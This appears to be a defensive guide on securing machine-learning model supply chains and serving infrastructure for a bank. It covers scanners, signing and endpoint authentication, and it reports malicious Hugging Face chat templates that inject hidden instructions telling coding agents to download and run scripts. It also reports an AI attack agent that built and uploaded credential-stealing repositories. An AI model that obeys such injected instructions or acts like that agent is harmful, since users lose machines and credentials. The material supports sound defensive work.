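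Templates are usually written in Jinja, a small language that programmers also use to build web pages. Jinja has conditions and loops and can insert fixed text. A GGUF file stores the template in its metadata. Repositories with safetensors or PyTorch weights usually keep it in `tokenizer_config.json` or `chat_template.jinja`.

A malicious template can try to break out of Jinja and run Python. Transformers processes templates in a sandbox that blocks the known methods, but an inference server that uses ordinary Jinja lacks that protection. Programs written in C++, such as llama.cpp, use their own restricted version of Jinja that does not rely on Python.

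A sandbox doesn't stop a template from changing the model's input, because the template produces that input. The template could add a sentence to the bank's instructions, either every time or only when a customer's message contains a certain phrase. The model would receive the extra sentence, but the chat window would not show it. Such a hidden instruction might make the model classify one merchant's disputes as already resolved.

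The damage from a poisoned template depends on what the model can do. If the model only sorts messages, the template can cause wrong answers. If the model controls an agent that can run commands, an attacker can use the template to instruct the agent to download and run a program.

### Malicious templates on Hugging Face

Researchers demonstrated poisoned templates in the laboratory before anyone reported real attacks. In late November 2026, the security site Malspark published a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, of which 226,310 contained GGUF files. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

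Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k. Their files contained a Windows remote-control program, placed after the model's weights, where programs that load GGUF files do not read. On 26 November the publisher changed the chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran the command would extract the hidden program from the model file and start it. The official safetensors loader rejects files with extra data at the end, so the same hiding place would not work in a safetensors file.

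The other three models came from the account timdedid and targeted coding agents. When the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the phrase was "What is", so an ordinary question would have set it off.

| Account | Models | Downloads by 27 November | What an infection required |
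|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | A Windows user running the command in the model's answer |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | An agent able to run commands, and a model that followed the instruction |

Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected, although the title of Düzgün's post refers to "victims". Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person or automated system can download a model several times. Copies of the Mir2k models from before 26 November contained the hidden program but not the template that prompted users to run it. Since the count ended the next day, most of those 1,946 downloads were probably of the earlier version. The download figures also leave out a copy of one timdedid model on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

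Five models among 226,310 repositories is about one in 45,000, which suggests that such attacks were rare. However, a scan can find only the patterns it looks for in repositories that are still public. All five models had their safety restrictions removed, so the overall rate would be a poor guide to the risk for someone looking for models of that kind.

The Mir2k case also shows a limit of reviewing a repository once. A reviewer who read the template before 26 November would have found nothing wrong, but a server that fetched the latest version a few days later would have received the malicious one. Pinning the reviewed commit would have kept the new template out, although the hidden program would still have been in the file.

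### Credential stealers published by an AI agent

In the same week, JFrog reported malicious repositories that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested. The agent, ARTEX, is a tool for carrying out attacks and was running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the findings.

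On 24 November the agent's account published what looked like a version of Meta's Llama model. The repository used three routes to run the same kind of attack:

- An `auto_map` entry pointed to malicious Python files. This worked only if the user switched on the remote code flag.
- Two pickle files contained the same code. PyTorch 2.6 and later would block them with weights-only loading on.
- The chat template tried to escape from Jinja. Transformers' sandbox would stop it, but a server using ordinary Jinja might not.

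The code collected passwords and access keys from the machine's environment variables, and the credentials a program uses in Kubernetes, a system for running containers. It then uploaded them to a Hugging Face repository. A firewall that blocks unknown sites would have allowed the upload from any machine permitted to use Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup recommends letting model servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

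Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine and published its own API key and database password. Five hours later, the account published a second model without weights. It contained no pickle file for a scanner to find, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Data scientists should therefore not treat the absence of a warning as evidence that a model is safe.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no evidence of a real victim. The episode is better evidence of how easily an attacker can produce and revise such repositories than of harm. Defences already existed for each route, and a user running current versions of PyTorch and Transformers with the flag off would have been safe from all three.

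None of these settings helps if a user runs a malicious script by hand. Pluto Security describes a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` that required victims to run a script themselves. It still reached about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours and topped Hugging Face's list of trending models.

### Rules for downloading a model

The data scientist at the bank can avoid most of these problems by separating the download from the loading. She first downloads only the files she needs, from a commit she has reviewed:

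```
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download

folder = snapshot_download(
    "publisher/disputes",
    revision="<full commit hash>",
    allow_patterns=["*.safetensors", "*.json", "tokenizer.model"],
)
```

The list of patterns leaves out Python files, pickle files and separate template files. She then loads the model from the new folder with the environment variable `HF_HUB_OFFLINE` set to 1, which stops Hugging Face's libraries from contacting the hub. A configuration that names code in another repository should then cause an error, unless that code is already in the machine's cache. This would probably have blocked the kernel and LightGlue flaws even in the vulnerable versions. The Diffusers flaw in local loading would have had nothing to run, because the folder contains no Python files.

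The bank could adopt these rules for every model and dataset from outside:

- Leave `trust_remote_code` off, and search the bank's own programs for places that switch it on. If a model needs its own code, someone must read that code first, and the model must run on an isolated machine.
- Pin the full commit hash, not a branch or tag, and review the differences before changing it. Pin `code_revision` too if the code is in another repository.
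- Download files from an approved list of types, and refuse Python and pickle files by default. Don't run scripts or commands from a model's description page.
- Search downloaded `config.json` files for `_attn_implementation_internal`, the private field behind the kernel flaw. Pluto Security considers its presence in a file from the hub a warning sign.
- Read the chat template, including any in `tokenizer_config.json` or a GGUF file's metadata. Compare it with the one from the model's original developer, and investigate any web addresses, commands or conditions that depend on particular words in a message. A test conversation is not enough, because it may not contain the trigger.
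- Where possible, replace the template with a reviewed copy kept in the bank's own source code. vLLM accepts one through `--chat-template` and llama.cpp's server through `--chat-template-file`.
- Use Transformers 5.17.0 or later, Diffusers 0.38.0 or later and Datasets 4.0.0 or later, and check the versions inside containers as well as on laptops.

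## Scanning, converting and signing models before use

The bank's download rules work only if every data scientist follows them every time. It is safer to have one small team admit outside models and to restrict everyone else to loading models from the internal registry. The team then checks each version once, using tools and isolated machines that individual users are unlikely to have.

Suppose the bank wants a model that reads handwriting on scanned cheques, and the publisher offers it only as a pickle-based PyTorch file. It would go through these steps:

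| Step | What goes in | What the team decides | What the step can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quarantine | The repository's address and a full commit hash | Whether this is the intended publisher and version | A malicious publisher |
| 2. Identify the format | The downloaded files | Which files could run code, and which program would load them | A file that is valid in two formats |
| 3. Scan | The files and their real formats | Whether to continue, refuse the model or investigate | Unfamiliar attacks and altered weights |
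| 4. Convert | Any file that can run code | Whether the model works in a data-only format | Altered weights, which survive conversion |
| 5. Test | The converted model and sample outputs from the original | Whether the two behave alike and the model is good enough | Behaviour that the test inputs do not trigger |
| 6. Sign | The approved files | Exactly which files the bank has approved | Anything the earlier steps missed |
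| 7. Publish | The signed files | Who may use the model, and for what | Later tampering, if nobody checks the signature |

Quarantine is storage that no notebook or inference server can load from. Copying a file there does not run it. The team records the address, commit hash, date and a checksum of each file.

A file's name doesn't reliably indicate its format. A PyTorch file ending in `.bin`, for example, may be a bare pickle program, a TorchScript model or a ZIP archive containing a pickle program. ModelShield, a scanner described in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026), therefore checks the file's opening bytes as well as its name. It also flags files with programs hidden inside them and files under one kilobyte, which are too small to be real models.

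The team could refuse all pickle files at this point. For recent models, this would be less restrictive than it used to be. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). Kellas and colleagues measured 44.9% in March 2025, but they included older repositories, so the two figures do not show how fast pickle is declining. They do suggest that a bank choosing among new models can usually avoid pickle.

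### How scanners examine a model

Most model scanners read a pickle file's instructions and compare the functions named there with a list. ModelScan has a list of forbidden functions, so it misses any dangerous function its developers did not think of. Fickling has a short list of permitted functions and flags everything else, including many functions that ordinary models need. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, has both kinds of list.

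A list of the function names in a model file doesn't show how the file uses each function. For example, Python's `getattr` looks up part of an object by name. Many harmless image models call it while loading, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function. A scanner that relies on the list raises false alarms if it forbids `getattr` and may miss attacks if it permits it.

Other scanners load the model on an isolated machine and watch its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or contact another computer. Loading a normal model can produce thousands of these calls. One of these scanners, ModelShield, links each call to the loading or prediction step that caused it, then compares the sequence with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. A model matches a pattern if it reads a private login key and then sends data to an outside address, but not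 if it only reads the key. The median analysis took 12.3 seconds. This method can detect only what the model does during the test, so it misses code that runs only when the model receives a particular input.

A scanner can also fail because it reads a file differently from the program that later loads it. Python's developers have released six fixes since Applegate and Kellas reported that Python's own pickle readers can interpret the same file differently. Qin and colleagues tested ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on seven files from earlier research. Machine learning libraries could load the files, but none of the three scanners could analyse any of them. The admission team should keep its scanners and libraries up to date, and refuse or investigate any file that a scanner cannot finish analysing.

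### How often scanners are wrong

Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall, their restricted loader, with two existing scanners on 252 benign and 84 malicious models. ModelScan missed 9 malicious models and flagged 16 benign ones. Five of the misses involved functions not on its list of unsafe functions, and three involved files that loaded further content while running. ModelTracer, which monitors a model as it loads, raised no false alarms but missed 40 malicious models, partly because it did not track file reads and writes.

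Ali and Case later ran more tools on the same models and got identical results for ModelScan.

| Scanner | Method | Malicious models missed (of 84) | False alarms (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | List of forbidden functions | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Forbidden and permitted functions | 5 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden functions and signs of known vulnerabilities | 2 | 91 |
| Fickling | List of permitted functions | 82 | 252 |
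| ModelTracer | Watches loading | 40 | 0 |
| DynaHug | Compares system calls with those of normal models | 0 | 252 |
| ModelShield | Watches loading and prediction | 37 | 0 |

ModelShield's 37 misses overstate how much harmful code it fails to detect. In 23 cases, the supposedly malicious code ran but did nothing harmful, such as printing a message. Five more models needed software that was missing from the test machine, and ModelShield detected all five once Ali and Case had installed it. Another model was not malicious, as Qin and colleagues also found independently, so the collection contains at most 83 malicious models.

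Fickling's results show how much such figures depend on the test. In Ali and Case's experiment, it could not read PyTorch's archives and missed nearly every malicious model. Qin and colleagues used almost the same malicious models, and it missed only 1.2% of those it scanned. In both tests it flagged nearly every benign model, so with its default settings it would be of little use for blocking models automatically.

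A scanner may also give no verdict. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, tested three scanners on artificial pickle and PyTorch files, grouped into 70 malicious and 65 benign families. ModelScan reached a verdict on 67 of the 135 families, and all 67 verdicts were correct. But it did not finish analysing 48 malicious families, so a pipeline that admitted every file that raised no alert would have let in more than two thirds of the malicious families. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes a real case in which two malicious models on the hub went unflagged, apparently because PickleScan did not recognise the file as pickle.

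Using several scanners helps when one of them fails, but their false alarms accumulate. In the test by Lan and colleagues, ModelAudit detected all 70 malicious families and wrongly flagged 60 of the 65 benign ones. Refusing every file that any of the three scanners flagged produced the same two numbers. Hugging Face similarly displays the most severe label that any of its scanners assigns. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* reports that this caught an attack that only one scanner had detected, but also that harmless Keras models with Lambda layers received the label "Unsafe".

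Laboratory collections may not resemble what attackers currently publish. Ali and Case also used ModelShield to scan 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face in spring 2026 and found 41 malicious ones. ModelScan detected 29% of these, PickleScan 56%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. One of the 41, which gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine, had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times. The comparison favours ModelShield because it includes only the malicious models that ModelShield found, and the number it missed is unknown.

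### DITTO: judging how a file uses its functions

DITTO is a scanner for pickle-based models that tries to work out what a file would do with the functions it names. It has four stages:

1. **Finding the pickle program.** DITTO starts the library function that would normally load the model, such as `torch.load`, and lets it unpack the file. It takes over just before the library would run the pickle program. The scanner therefore examines the same program that a user would load.
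2. **Simulating it.** DITTO carries out routine instructions, such as those that build a list. When an instruction would import, call or change something outside PyTorch's approved list, DITTO puts a placeholder on the stack and records what would have happened.
3. **Removing routine steps.** Starting from each risky operation, DITTO traces backwards and keeps only the steps that contributed to it. This reduces the average record from 2,995 steps to 404.
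4. **Judging the rest.** A language model, by default DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the remaining steps. It classifies the file as likely benign or likely malicious and gives reasons that a person can compare with the record.

One malicious file in the study calls `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. DITTO reduced the file's 258 steps to two that a person could check in a minute: the import of `eval` and the call that passed it the attacker's text.

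Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on PickleBench, a collection of 959 benign and 92 malicious models that they assembled partly from the PickleBall collection. The error rates below exclude models that a scanner could not analyse.

| Scanner | Models analysed (of 1,051) | Benign models flagged | Malicious models missed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 s |
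| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 s |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 s |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.2 s |

DITTO's figures are averages over three runs, because a language model may give different answers each time. The runs produced 20 false alarms in total. In 7 of these, the verdict contradicted the language model's reasoning, and in the other 13, the record contained too little information to show that the file was harmless. Removing the third stage raised false alarms from 7 to 50.

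DITTO's accuracy also depends on which language model it uses. It missed 24 malicious models with GPT-4.1-nano, all of them demonstrations that did no real damage, and made no mistakes with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite. An organisation that replaces the language model should therefore repeat the tests.

These are the best published results for a pickle scanner, but the same team built the tool and the benchmark, and the malicious files were mostly known examples. An attacker who expected DITTO could also put text in a file to influence the language model. DITTO still flagged the file when Qin and colleagues tried this, but one test is too little evidence to rely on. DITTO also can't assess chat templates, Python files in the repository or altered weights.

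### Why most alerts are false

Even a small false alarm rate produces mostly false alerts when malicious models are rare. Malspark's scan found 5 malicious repositories among the 226,310 on Hugging Face that contained GGUF files. Imagine a scanner that catches all five and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless repositories:

- There are 226,310 − 5 = 226,305 harmless repositories.
- The scanner wrongly flags 1% of them, or about 2,263.
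- It raises 2,263 + 5 = 2,268 alerts in total.
- The share of alerts that are real is 5 ÷ 2,268, or about 0.2%.

A reviewer would have to examine about 450 harmless repositories for each malicious one. The 1% is hypothetical, but real scanners raise alerts about that often. According to The Next Web (2026), the security firm Protect AI examined more than four million models on Hugging Face and reported unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 (about 1.3%). The number of false alerts among these is unknown.

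Hugging Face's labels for popular models show the same problem. Among 8,859 files with a valid scan result, Qin and colleagues found 2,998 labelled "caution" and 21 labelled "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious.

A larger share of alerts are real when malicious models are more common. Ali and Case found 41 malicious models in 105,000. On that many models, a scanner with a 1% false alarm rate would raise about 1,050 false alerts and up to 41 real ones, so at most about 4% of its alerts would be real.

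An organisation that admits only a few models can handle false alarms much more easily than a public hub can. If the bank considers 200 models a year, a 1% false-positive rate means about two false alarms. If malicious models were as rare as in Malspark's scan, the bank would encounter one about every 226 years, so almost every alert would be false. But staff can investigate two alerts a year thoroughly, and the bank can often choose a different model. The scanner's actual error rate matters more at this scale. With 200 pickle models a year, PickleScan's rate on PickleBench would mean about 57 false alarms, and DITTO's one or two.

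The bank's choices also change how likely each model is to be malicious. Models from well-known publishers are probably less risky than those from the average repository. A team that looks for models without safety restrictions, like the five that Malspark found, faces a higher risk. If one in 1,000 such models were malicious, about 9% of alerts would be real. An alert therefore deserves more attention when the publisher is unknown or the model is of a kind attackers favour.

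### Converting pickle files safely

Converting the cheque model to safetensors would mean later users don't have to load pickle, but the converter must first load the original file, and loading it can run malicious code. A scan with no alerts doesn't justify converting the model on an ordinary laptop, because scanners miss many malicious files.

The team should therefore convert the model on a temporary machine with no passwords and no network access (see "Isolating the workloads that must still run untrusted code"):

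1. Copy the file and the necessary software to the machine, then disconnect it.
2. Load the file with weights-only loading. If PyTorch refuses it, decide whether the model is worth loading without restrictions, and do so only on this machine.
3. Save the weights as safetensors and any other necessary settings as plain JSON.
4. Run the original model on a set of test inputs and save its outputs in a plain data format.
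5. Copy out only these files, then delete the machine.

If malicious code ran on the isolated machine, it could have changed anything that machine produced, including the weights and saved outputs. The team should therefore open the safetensors file on another machine with the official loader, and run the converted model there using source code from the library's developers. The file can't carry the attacker's code out of the isolated machine, although it may contain altered weights.

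Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall by comparing each model's prediction with and without restrictions, and a similar test can compare a converted model with the original. For the four libraries whose models had loaded with some parts missing, they repeated the test on larger collections of text, speech or images. All the models that had passed the first test again gave the same results with and without restrictions. A single test input is a quick first check, but a larger set is more likely to exercise parts of the model that the first input did not reach.

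After converting a model to safetensors, the team can first check that every tensor has the same name, shape, number type and values as in the original. It should then run both versions in evaluation mode, which turns off the random steps that some models use during training, and compare their outputs. With the same software and hardware, the outputs should normally be identical.

Conversion to ONNX can cause small differences in the arithmetic, so the comparison needs a tolerance. PyTorch's `torch.testing.assert_close` function accepts a converted value if

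|converted − original| ≤ *a* + *r* × |original|

where *a* is an absolute tolerance and *r* a relative one. Suppose the bank converts its fraud model with *a* = 0.00001 and *r* = 0.0001. For a score near 0.9, the permitted difference is about 0.0001. An original score of 0.89998 and a converted score of 0.90001 would pass. But if the bank blocks payments at 0.9 and above, the converted model would block a payment that the original allowed. The team should therefore also count how many decisions change, and include cases near the threshold in the test set.

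Matching outputs show that the conversion worked. If the publisher hid a backdoor in the weights, both versions will have it, so the outputs will still match.

### How model signing works

A signature lets an inference server check that it is about to load exactly the files the bank approved. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for this in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers the whole model, including its weights, configuration and tokenizer.

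To sign a model, the tool does the following:

1. It calculates a cryptographic hash of each file, a kind of checksum, usually with the SHA-256 method.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the signer has.
4. It stores the manifest and signature in a separate file, so the model itself stays unchanged.

To verify the model, a program checks that the expected signer signed the manifest. It then recalculates the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with those in the manifest. This comparison would reveal the altered weight in the earlier safetensors example, which the loader's checks miss.

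*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that signing one manifest is better than signing each file separately, because users would otherwise have to collect and check many signatures, and the files could become inconsistent with one another. For very large models, the tool can save time by hashing portions of a file separately. Users can also verify only the files they need, such as the safetensors version in a repository that also offers pickle. The bank's servers should reject any file that is missing from the manifest, because otherwise an attacker could add a Python file to a valid model.

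The signer can use an ordinary key pair, a certificate from the organisation's own system, or the software-signing service Sigstore. With Sigstore, the signer logs in and receives a short-lived certificate, so there is no permanent key to steal. Sigstore also records the signing in a log that others can inspect. A bank that doesn't want to publish these records can run a private copy of the service.

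The program that verifies the model must know whose signature to expect. Anyone can create a key and produce a valid signature with it. For a Sigstore signature, a command might look like this:

```
model_signing verify cheque-reader/ \
  --signature cheque-reader.sig \
  --identity "models@bank.example" \
  --identity_provider "https://login.bank.example"
```

### Who signs models

NVIDIA has used the standard since March 2025 for all models it publishes in its NGC Catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NVIDIA instructs users to download its public certificate from the NGC service. An attacker who controlled that service might be able to replace both the model and the certificate, so the bank should obtain the certificate once, check it and keep its own copy.

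IBM provides signatures for its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype at Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signed models automatically during upload using the uploader's Kaggle identity. Such a signature shows which account uploaded a model, but someone who stole the account could also sign with it.

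These examples don't show how many models on public hubs are signed. For now, the bank should check a publisher's signature when there is one, but requiring a signature for every outside model might exclude many that the bank needs.

### What the bank's own signature adds

Converting the cheque model changes its files, so a signature from the publisher would no longer match. The bank therefore signs the converted version itself. CoSAI recommends verifying a model after download and again immediately before loading it, because someone could change the files in between.

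In JFrog's scenario, an attacker who took over the registry could still add code to every stored model, but the second check would make inference servers refuse the altered files. This works only if the attacker can't use the signing key, so the key must not be on the registry server or on data scientists' machines. The servers must also refuse unsigned models, or the attacker could delete the signature.

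A signature proves where the files came from and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are safe. If the publisher of the Mir2k models had signed them, they would have passed verification despite their malicious templates. The bank's signature gives more assurance because the bank scans, converts and tests the files before signing them, but the signed files still contain anything those steps missed.

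A valid signature does not show that a version is current. Someone with permission to move the "champion" alias could point it at an older fraud model with a known weakness, and that model's signature would still be valid. The bank therefore needs to restrict who can move the alias, and to remove versions it no longer trusts.

The team also needs to find models that it should not have admitted. It can rescan the quarantined originals when scanners improve, and search its records when researchers report a malicious file. A converted model's manifest lists only the new files, so the team should keep the checksums it recorded in quarantine. Without them, it could not match a report about the publisher's pickle file to the safetensors version running on its servers.

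## Requiring authentication on platform services

The bank's admission process checks only the models that pass through it, but an outsider who can send requests to a platform may be able to run code there without supplying a model.

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads Python programs across many machines. Its developer, Anyscale, lists Uber, Amazon and OpenAI among the organisations that use it in production, as TechTarget reported. A missing login exposes a service's data and functions, and Ray's main function is running code. According to Ray's security guide, anyone who can reach the ports of certain services can run code on the cluster by submitting a job, calling the dashboard's web addresses or sending a serialized Python object, all of which are normal uses of the software.

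Attackers can misuse Ollama servers, which run language models on their owners' computers. Sysdig described a case in June 2026 in which an attacker found an Ollama server open to the internet and, without exploiting a software flaw, used its model to power an attack tool. Self-hosted servers lack the bills and usage limits that might reveal such misuse of a rented model. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that attackers have built an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

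### Default settings

The table shows the defaults of several products in late 2026. The last column applies to a server that other people can reach and that has no login.

| Product | Who can connect by default | Login by default | What a stranger could do without a login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray 2.52 to 2.58 | The same machine, for the dashboard | Off | Run code on every machine in the cluster |
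| Ray 2.59 and 2.60 | The same machine, for the dashboard | On for some local clusters | As above |
| Ray 2.61 and later | The same machine, for the dashboard | On | As above |
| MLflow | The same machine | Off | Read and change experiments and registered models |
| Jupyter | The same machine | On, with a random token | Run code on the notebook's machine |
| Ollama | The same machine | Off | Use, copy, download and create models |
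| vLLM | Any machine that can reach it | Off | Query the model, pause the server, alter the weights |
| OpenShift AI 3.0 (Ray clusters) | Restricted by the platform | On | Run code on the cluster |

Red Hat sells OpenShift AI, a platform built on Kubernetes. The company applies network isolation, authentication and access control to Ray clusters as platform policy, so individual data scientists don't have to set them up.

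Ray's developers are introducing authentication in stages. In version 2.59, a Python script that starts its own local cluster automatically creates and uses a token, which is a long random password. The command `ray start --head`, which starts a cluster's main machine, turns authentication on only if it finds an existing token. Otherwise it logs a warning and starts the cluster without authentication. According to Ray's development documentation, from version 2.61 the command fails if there is no token, and machines without the right token cannot join. Operators should therefore distribute tokens before upgrading, or their clusters will stop working. They can still turn authentication off with `RAY_AUTH_MODE=disabled`.

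Accepting only local connections protects a laptop well, but that protection ends when a colleague needs access. Ollama users often give it by setting `OLLAMA_HOST` to `0.0.0.0`, which makes the server listen on all the machine's network addresses without adding a login.

### Which endpoints an API key covers

vLLM's operators can require an API key with the `--api-key` option. The key protects only endpoints whose addresses begin with `/v1`, `/v2` or `/inference`. Several functions are also available at other addresses, as vLLM's security guide shows:

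| Function | Address that requires the key | Address that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Getting an answer from the model | `/v1/chat/completions` | `/invocations` |
| Scoring texts | `/v1/score` | `/score` |
| Ranking search results | `/v1/rerank` | `/rerank` |
| Loading an adapter, if enabled | `/v1/load_lora_adapter` | – |
| Updating the model's weights | – | `/update_weights` |

The `/invocations` endpoint, which exists for compatibility with Amazon SageMaker, returns the same answers as the protected endpoints but doesn't require the key. Oddly, a caller needs the key to load a small adapter but not to change the whole model, as the last two rows show.

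vLLM's guide also contradicts itself about `/inference/v1/generate`. It lists the endpoint as protected, then names it among those that attackers can use without credentials. An operator who uses this endpoint should test it. The optional gRPC interface has no authentication at all.

Other inference servers have similar gaps. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* describes an API key for generative endpoints that begin with `/v3`, and recommends a reverse proxy to encrypt traffic and authorise users. Red Hat's instructions for its version of vLLM describe the API key as basic protection.

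### Setting up access step by step

Suppose the bank runs the model that sorts messages about disputed payments on vLLM, and engineers retrain it on a Ray cluster.

An engineer can stop other machines from connecting directly to vLLM by starting it with `--host 127.0.0.1`, the address a computer uses for itself. Containers make this harder. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026), a German article about open Ollama servers, notes that Ollama's own Docker example publishes the port with `-p 11434:11434`, which lets other machines connect. A rule in `ufw`, a common Linux firewall tool, does not block them because Docker routes the traffic around it. Writing `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` keeps the port local, although Docker versions before 28.0.0 could still let in machines on the same local network segment.

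A web page open in a user's browser may also reach a server that outsiders cannot contact directly. In DNS rebinding, an attacker's domain name first points to the attacker's website and then to an address on the user's machine or network. The browser treats both as the same site, so the page can send requests to the server and read the replies. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes how such a page could reach an Ollama server that requires no login and plant lasting instructions in its model.

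**Adding an authenticating proxy.** The bank puts a reverse proxy on the same machine. The proxy accepts encrypted connections, checks the caller's identity and forwards only requests for `/v1/chat/completions`. This blocks the endpoints that vLLM's key leaves open. Not every proxy checks who is calling. KIberblick notes that the nginx example in Ollama's documentation only forwards requests, and operators have to add the login themselves.

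A proxy can also undermine a server's own login. Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026) describes a flaw in GPUStack, a platform for managing GPUs and serving models, that gave anyone administrator access if a reverse proxy ran on the same host. This probably happened because the software trusted requests from its own machine and the proxy made every request look local. Attackers have exploited the flaw. Suriq advises operators to upgrade to version 2.2.2, revoke any API keys they don't recognise and replace cloud credentials, because upgrading does not remove access an attacker already has.

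Staff log in to the proxy through the bank's existing sign-on system, and each program has its own identity. If a credential leaks, the bank can block that person or program without interrupting the others. It can also use its logs to see which person or program made each request. Credentials should also expire quickly. If an access token lasts an hour, a thief can use it for at most an hour, unless they have also stolen the means to renew it.

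Ray's tokens fall short of this standard. According to Ray's documentation, everyone who uses a cluster shares one token, which never expires and is stored in an unencrypted file. If an engineer leaves the bank, someone has to restart the cluster with a new token and distribute it to every machine and user. Ray's guide to KubeRay, which runs Ray on Kubernetes, explains that it can at least generate a random token for each cluster. Another Ray guide shows how an administrator can instead use Kubernetes permissions to grant each user access separately.

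**Separating permissions.** Querying a model, uploading one and running a job carry very different risks, so the bank assigns them separately:

| Person or program | Query the disputes model | Upload models | Run jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes application | Yes | No | No |
| Data scientists | Yes | No | On a test cluster |
| Model admission team | Yes | Yes | No |
| Retraining pipeline | No | New versions of its own model | On the training cluster |

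The bank should be as strict about uploads as about jobs, because both can run code. vLLM has a single API key, so if adapter loading is on, any application with the key can load adapters as well as query the model. The proxy therefore has to distinguish between callers. Ray does not separate jobs or users within a cluster. Its developers recommend separate clusters for work that needs isolation, which is why the data scientists in the table have a test cluster.

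### Channels between workers

A login on the public interface does not protect the connections behind it. If a model is too large for one machine, vLLM can divide it among several workers, which exchange data and instructions over the network. Developers often use pickle for such messages. A worker that accepts pickle data from anyone can be taken over as follows:

1. The worker opens a port and waits for messages.
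2. An attacker who can reach the port connects and sends a malicious pickle program. The worker does not ask for a password.
3. The worker deserializes the message, which runs the attacker's code.

vLLM's developers fixed such a flaw in 2025 (CVE-2025-32444). The software's connection to Mooncake, a system for moving data between inference servers, accepted pickle messages on all network interfaces. Only servers that used Mooncake were affected.

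vLLM's guide describes all communication between its machines as insecure by default. Part of the reason is PyTorch's system for distributed computing, which accepts connections from anywhere without checks and sends messages unencrypted. PyTorch's developers left out authorisation for the sake of speed. vLLM can use this system even on a single machine, so a server with no other workers may still open an extra port to the network. The bank's firewall should therefore block every incoming connection except those to the proxy, and let only workers reach each other's internal ports.

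Ray's token also covers most internal traffic. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) lists the cluster's internal control services as protected and some communication within a single machine as exempt. But without encryption, Ray sends the token in readable form, so anyone who can observe the traffic can copy and reuse it.

Mutual TLS deals with both problems by encrypting a connection and making each side prove its identity with a certificate. vLLM's internal channels lack built-in mutual TLS, but a small proxy beside each worker can add it. The bank should still keep the workers on a separate network, since Ray's developers warn that encryption does not replace isolation. A certificate shows which worker sent a message, but the receiver still unpickles whatever the message contains, so one hijacked worker could attack the others (see "Isolating the workloads that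 must still run untrusted code").

Workers can also receive harmful data through shared folders. vLLM loads files from its cache without checking their integrity, and some are in formats that can run code. Only the vLLM process should have write access to the cache.

### Testing with an anonymous request

The engineer tests the finished set-up from another network, such as a phone's hotspot, without logging in:

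```
curl -m 5 -i https://disputes.bank.example/v1/models
curl -m 5 -i https://disputes.bank.example/version
curl -m 5 -i http://<server address>:8000/version
```

The first two requests go through the proxy, which should refuse them. The third bypasses the proxy and should get no answer. All three are read-only. vLLM answers requests for `/version` without a key, so it is a good test of whether the proxy blocks endpoints that the key does not protect.

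Red Hat's version of vLLM returns status code 200 for a request with the right key, 401 for one with no key and 403 for one with an invalid key. The engineer should also try an upload with a credential that permits only queries, because testing with an anonymous request would not show that every logged-in user has too many permissions.

A service may still be exposed even if a request to it times out. KIberblick advises checking other ports, domain names and tunnels, as well as IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, which may have different firewall rules. On an open Ollama server, an address ending in `/api/tags` returns the list of installed models. If nobody at the organisation can explain a model on the list, Rapid7, a security company, recommends treating the server as compromised. The operator should then disconnect it, save the evidence, replace every credential it could read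 and rebuild it, because deleting the unfamiliar model is not enough.

### The dispute over Ray

In November 2023, researchers published five CVEs for Ray. Anyscale soon fixed four, but not CVE-2023-48022, which was that the service that accepts jobs had no login. Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) argues that this was neither a vulnerability nor a bug, because Ray exists to run its users' code and a flaw that lets someone run code gives no extra power to a person who can already submit a job. Operators had to use network controls to keep untrusted people away from the cluster. Anyscale had considered adding a login but feared users would rely on it too much and neglect those controls.

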